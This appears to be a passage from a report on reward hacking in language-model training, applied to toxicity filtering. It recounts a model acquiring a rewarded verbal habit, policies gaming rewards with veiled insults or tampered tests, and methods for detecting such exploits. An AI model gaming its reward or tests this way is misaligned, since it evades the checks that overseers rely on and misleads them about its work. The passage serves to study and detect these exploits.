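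OpenAI also tracked the habit during training. Although the reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. The company removed the reward and filtered out training data that contained the words, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and picked up the habit too.

The same comparison would work for toxicity. If readers suspect that a policy has become more sarcastic about immigrants, the evaluator can collect sarcastic and neutral outputs for the same prompts and compare their rewards. A higher reward for the sarcastic outputs would explain the change. But this method works only if somebody notices the habit first. OpenAI began looking for creature words because users had complained about the model's manner and a safety researcher had happened to see a few mentions of goblins in its outputs.

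### Automatic detection of exploited rewards

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 try to automatically detect when a model exploits its reward. Their tests cover coding, games and general assistant tasks, so their accuracy on toxicity is unknown.

The largest comparison, *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026), tested whether six language models could tell if an output had earned its reward honestly, using about 5,000 examples from six public datasets. One task is to write a recommendation letter whose score depends partly on how many positive words it contains, and the dishonest answer uses many superlatives. The two best models that completed the test were right about 93% of the time. Given a random pair of one dishonest and one honest example, the best of them, Qwen 3.5 Flash, would rate the dishonest one as more suspicious about 96% of the time. GPT-5 Nano did much worse and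 flagged 35% of the honest examples as dishonest.

Even the good detectors would produce many false alarms when exploits are rare. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite flagged only 2.2% of the honest examples. At that rate, if one output in 100 were dishonest and the model caught every one, more than two-thirds of its alarms would still be false.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the data. The four strongest models with complete results were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on two datasets of long transcripts in which a model uses tools. Quan and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model on five of the six datasets and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. Training improved its results on five datasets but made them much worse on the other.

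These detectors have an advantage they would lack in detoxification, because in many of the examples the transcript shows how the task is scored or how the model tampered with a test. A veiled insult contains no such clue, so the detector would have to recognise the insult itself, which the reward classifier has already failed to do.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict the problem before a large training run. Their simulator learns from a few small runs how exploits spread, then estimates when at least half of the outputs in a larger run will be exploits. They fitted it to ten runs of a 600-million-parameter model and tested it on eight training plans for a four-billion-parameter model. Its typical error was 11.3%. Estimating from five actual runs of the same plan gave a typical error of 23.5%, probably because the timing varies so much from run to run.

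Exploits did not always take over sooner when they were more common at the start. Sampling more outputs per prompt can help a policy find neutral text, but it also made exploits spread faster. Deng and colleagues chose a better order for the training tasks, which let them train for almost twice as long before exploits took over. All the tests used programming problems with known loopholes. A version for toxicity would need to count veiled insults in the small runs, so it would still depend on a good way to recognise them.

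In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) tested detectors on games and simulated robots. The detectors caught 81.7% of the cases that experts had labelled as exploits, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct. Some detectors compare the reward with a separate measure of success, such as completing the game. In detoxification, the closest equivalent is a human rating, which is too expensive to collect for every output.

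Other methods use the models' internal representations. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) measures how far an output lies from typical ones in the reward model's internal representation, and proposes using this distance to decide when to stop training. That should help if the policy drifts into strange text, but it would be less useful against veiled insults that the reference model already wrote fairly often, since they might not look unusual.

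*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) instead trains simple classifiers on the policy's internal activity. It finds that signs of an exploit often appear there before they are visible in the finished output, though the experiments used a single benchmark. If a policy's veiled insults activate some of the same features as its open ones, such a classifier might detect abuse that a text classifier misses, but it would need testing on human-labelled examples.
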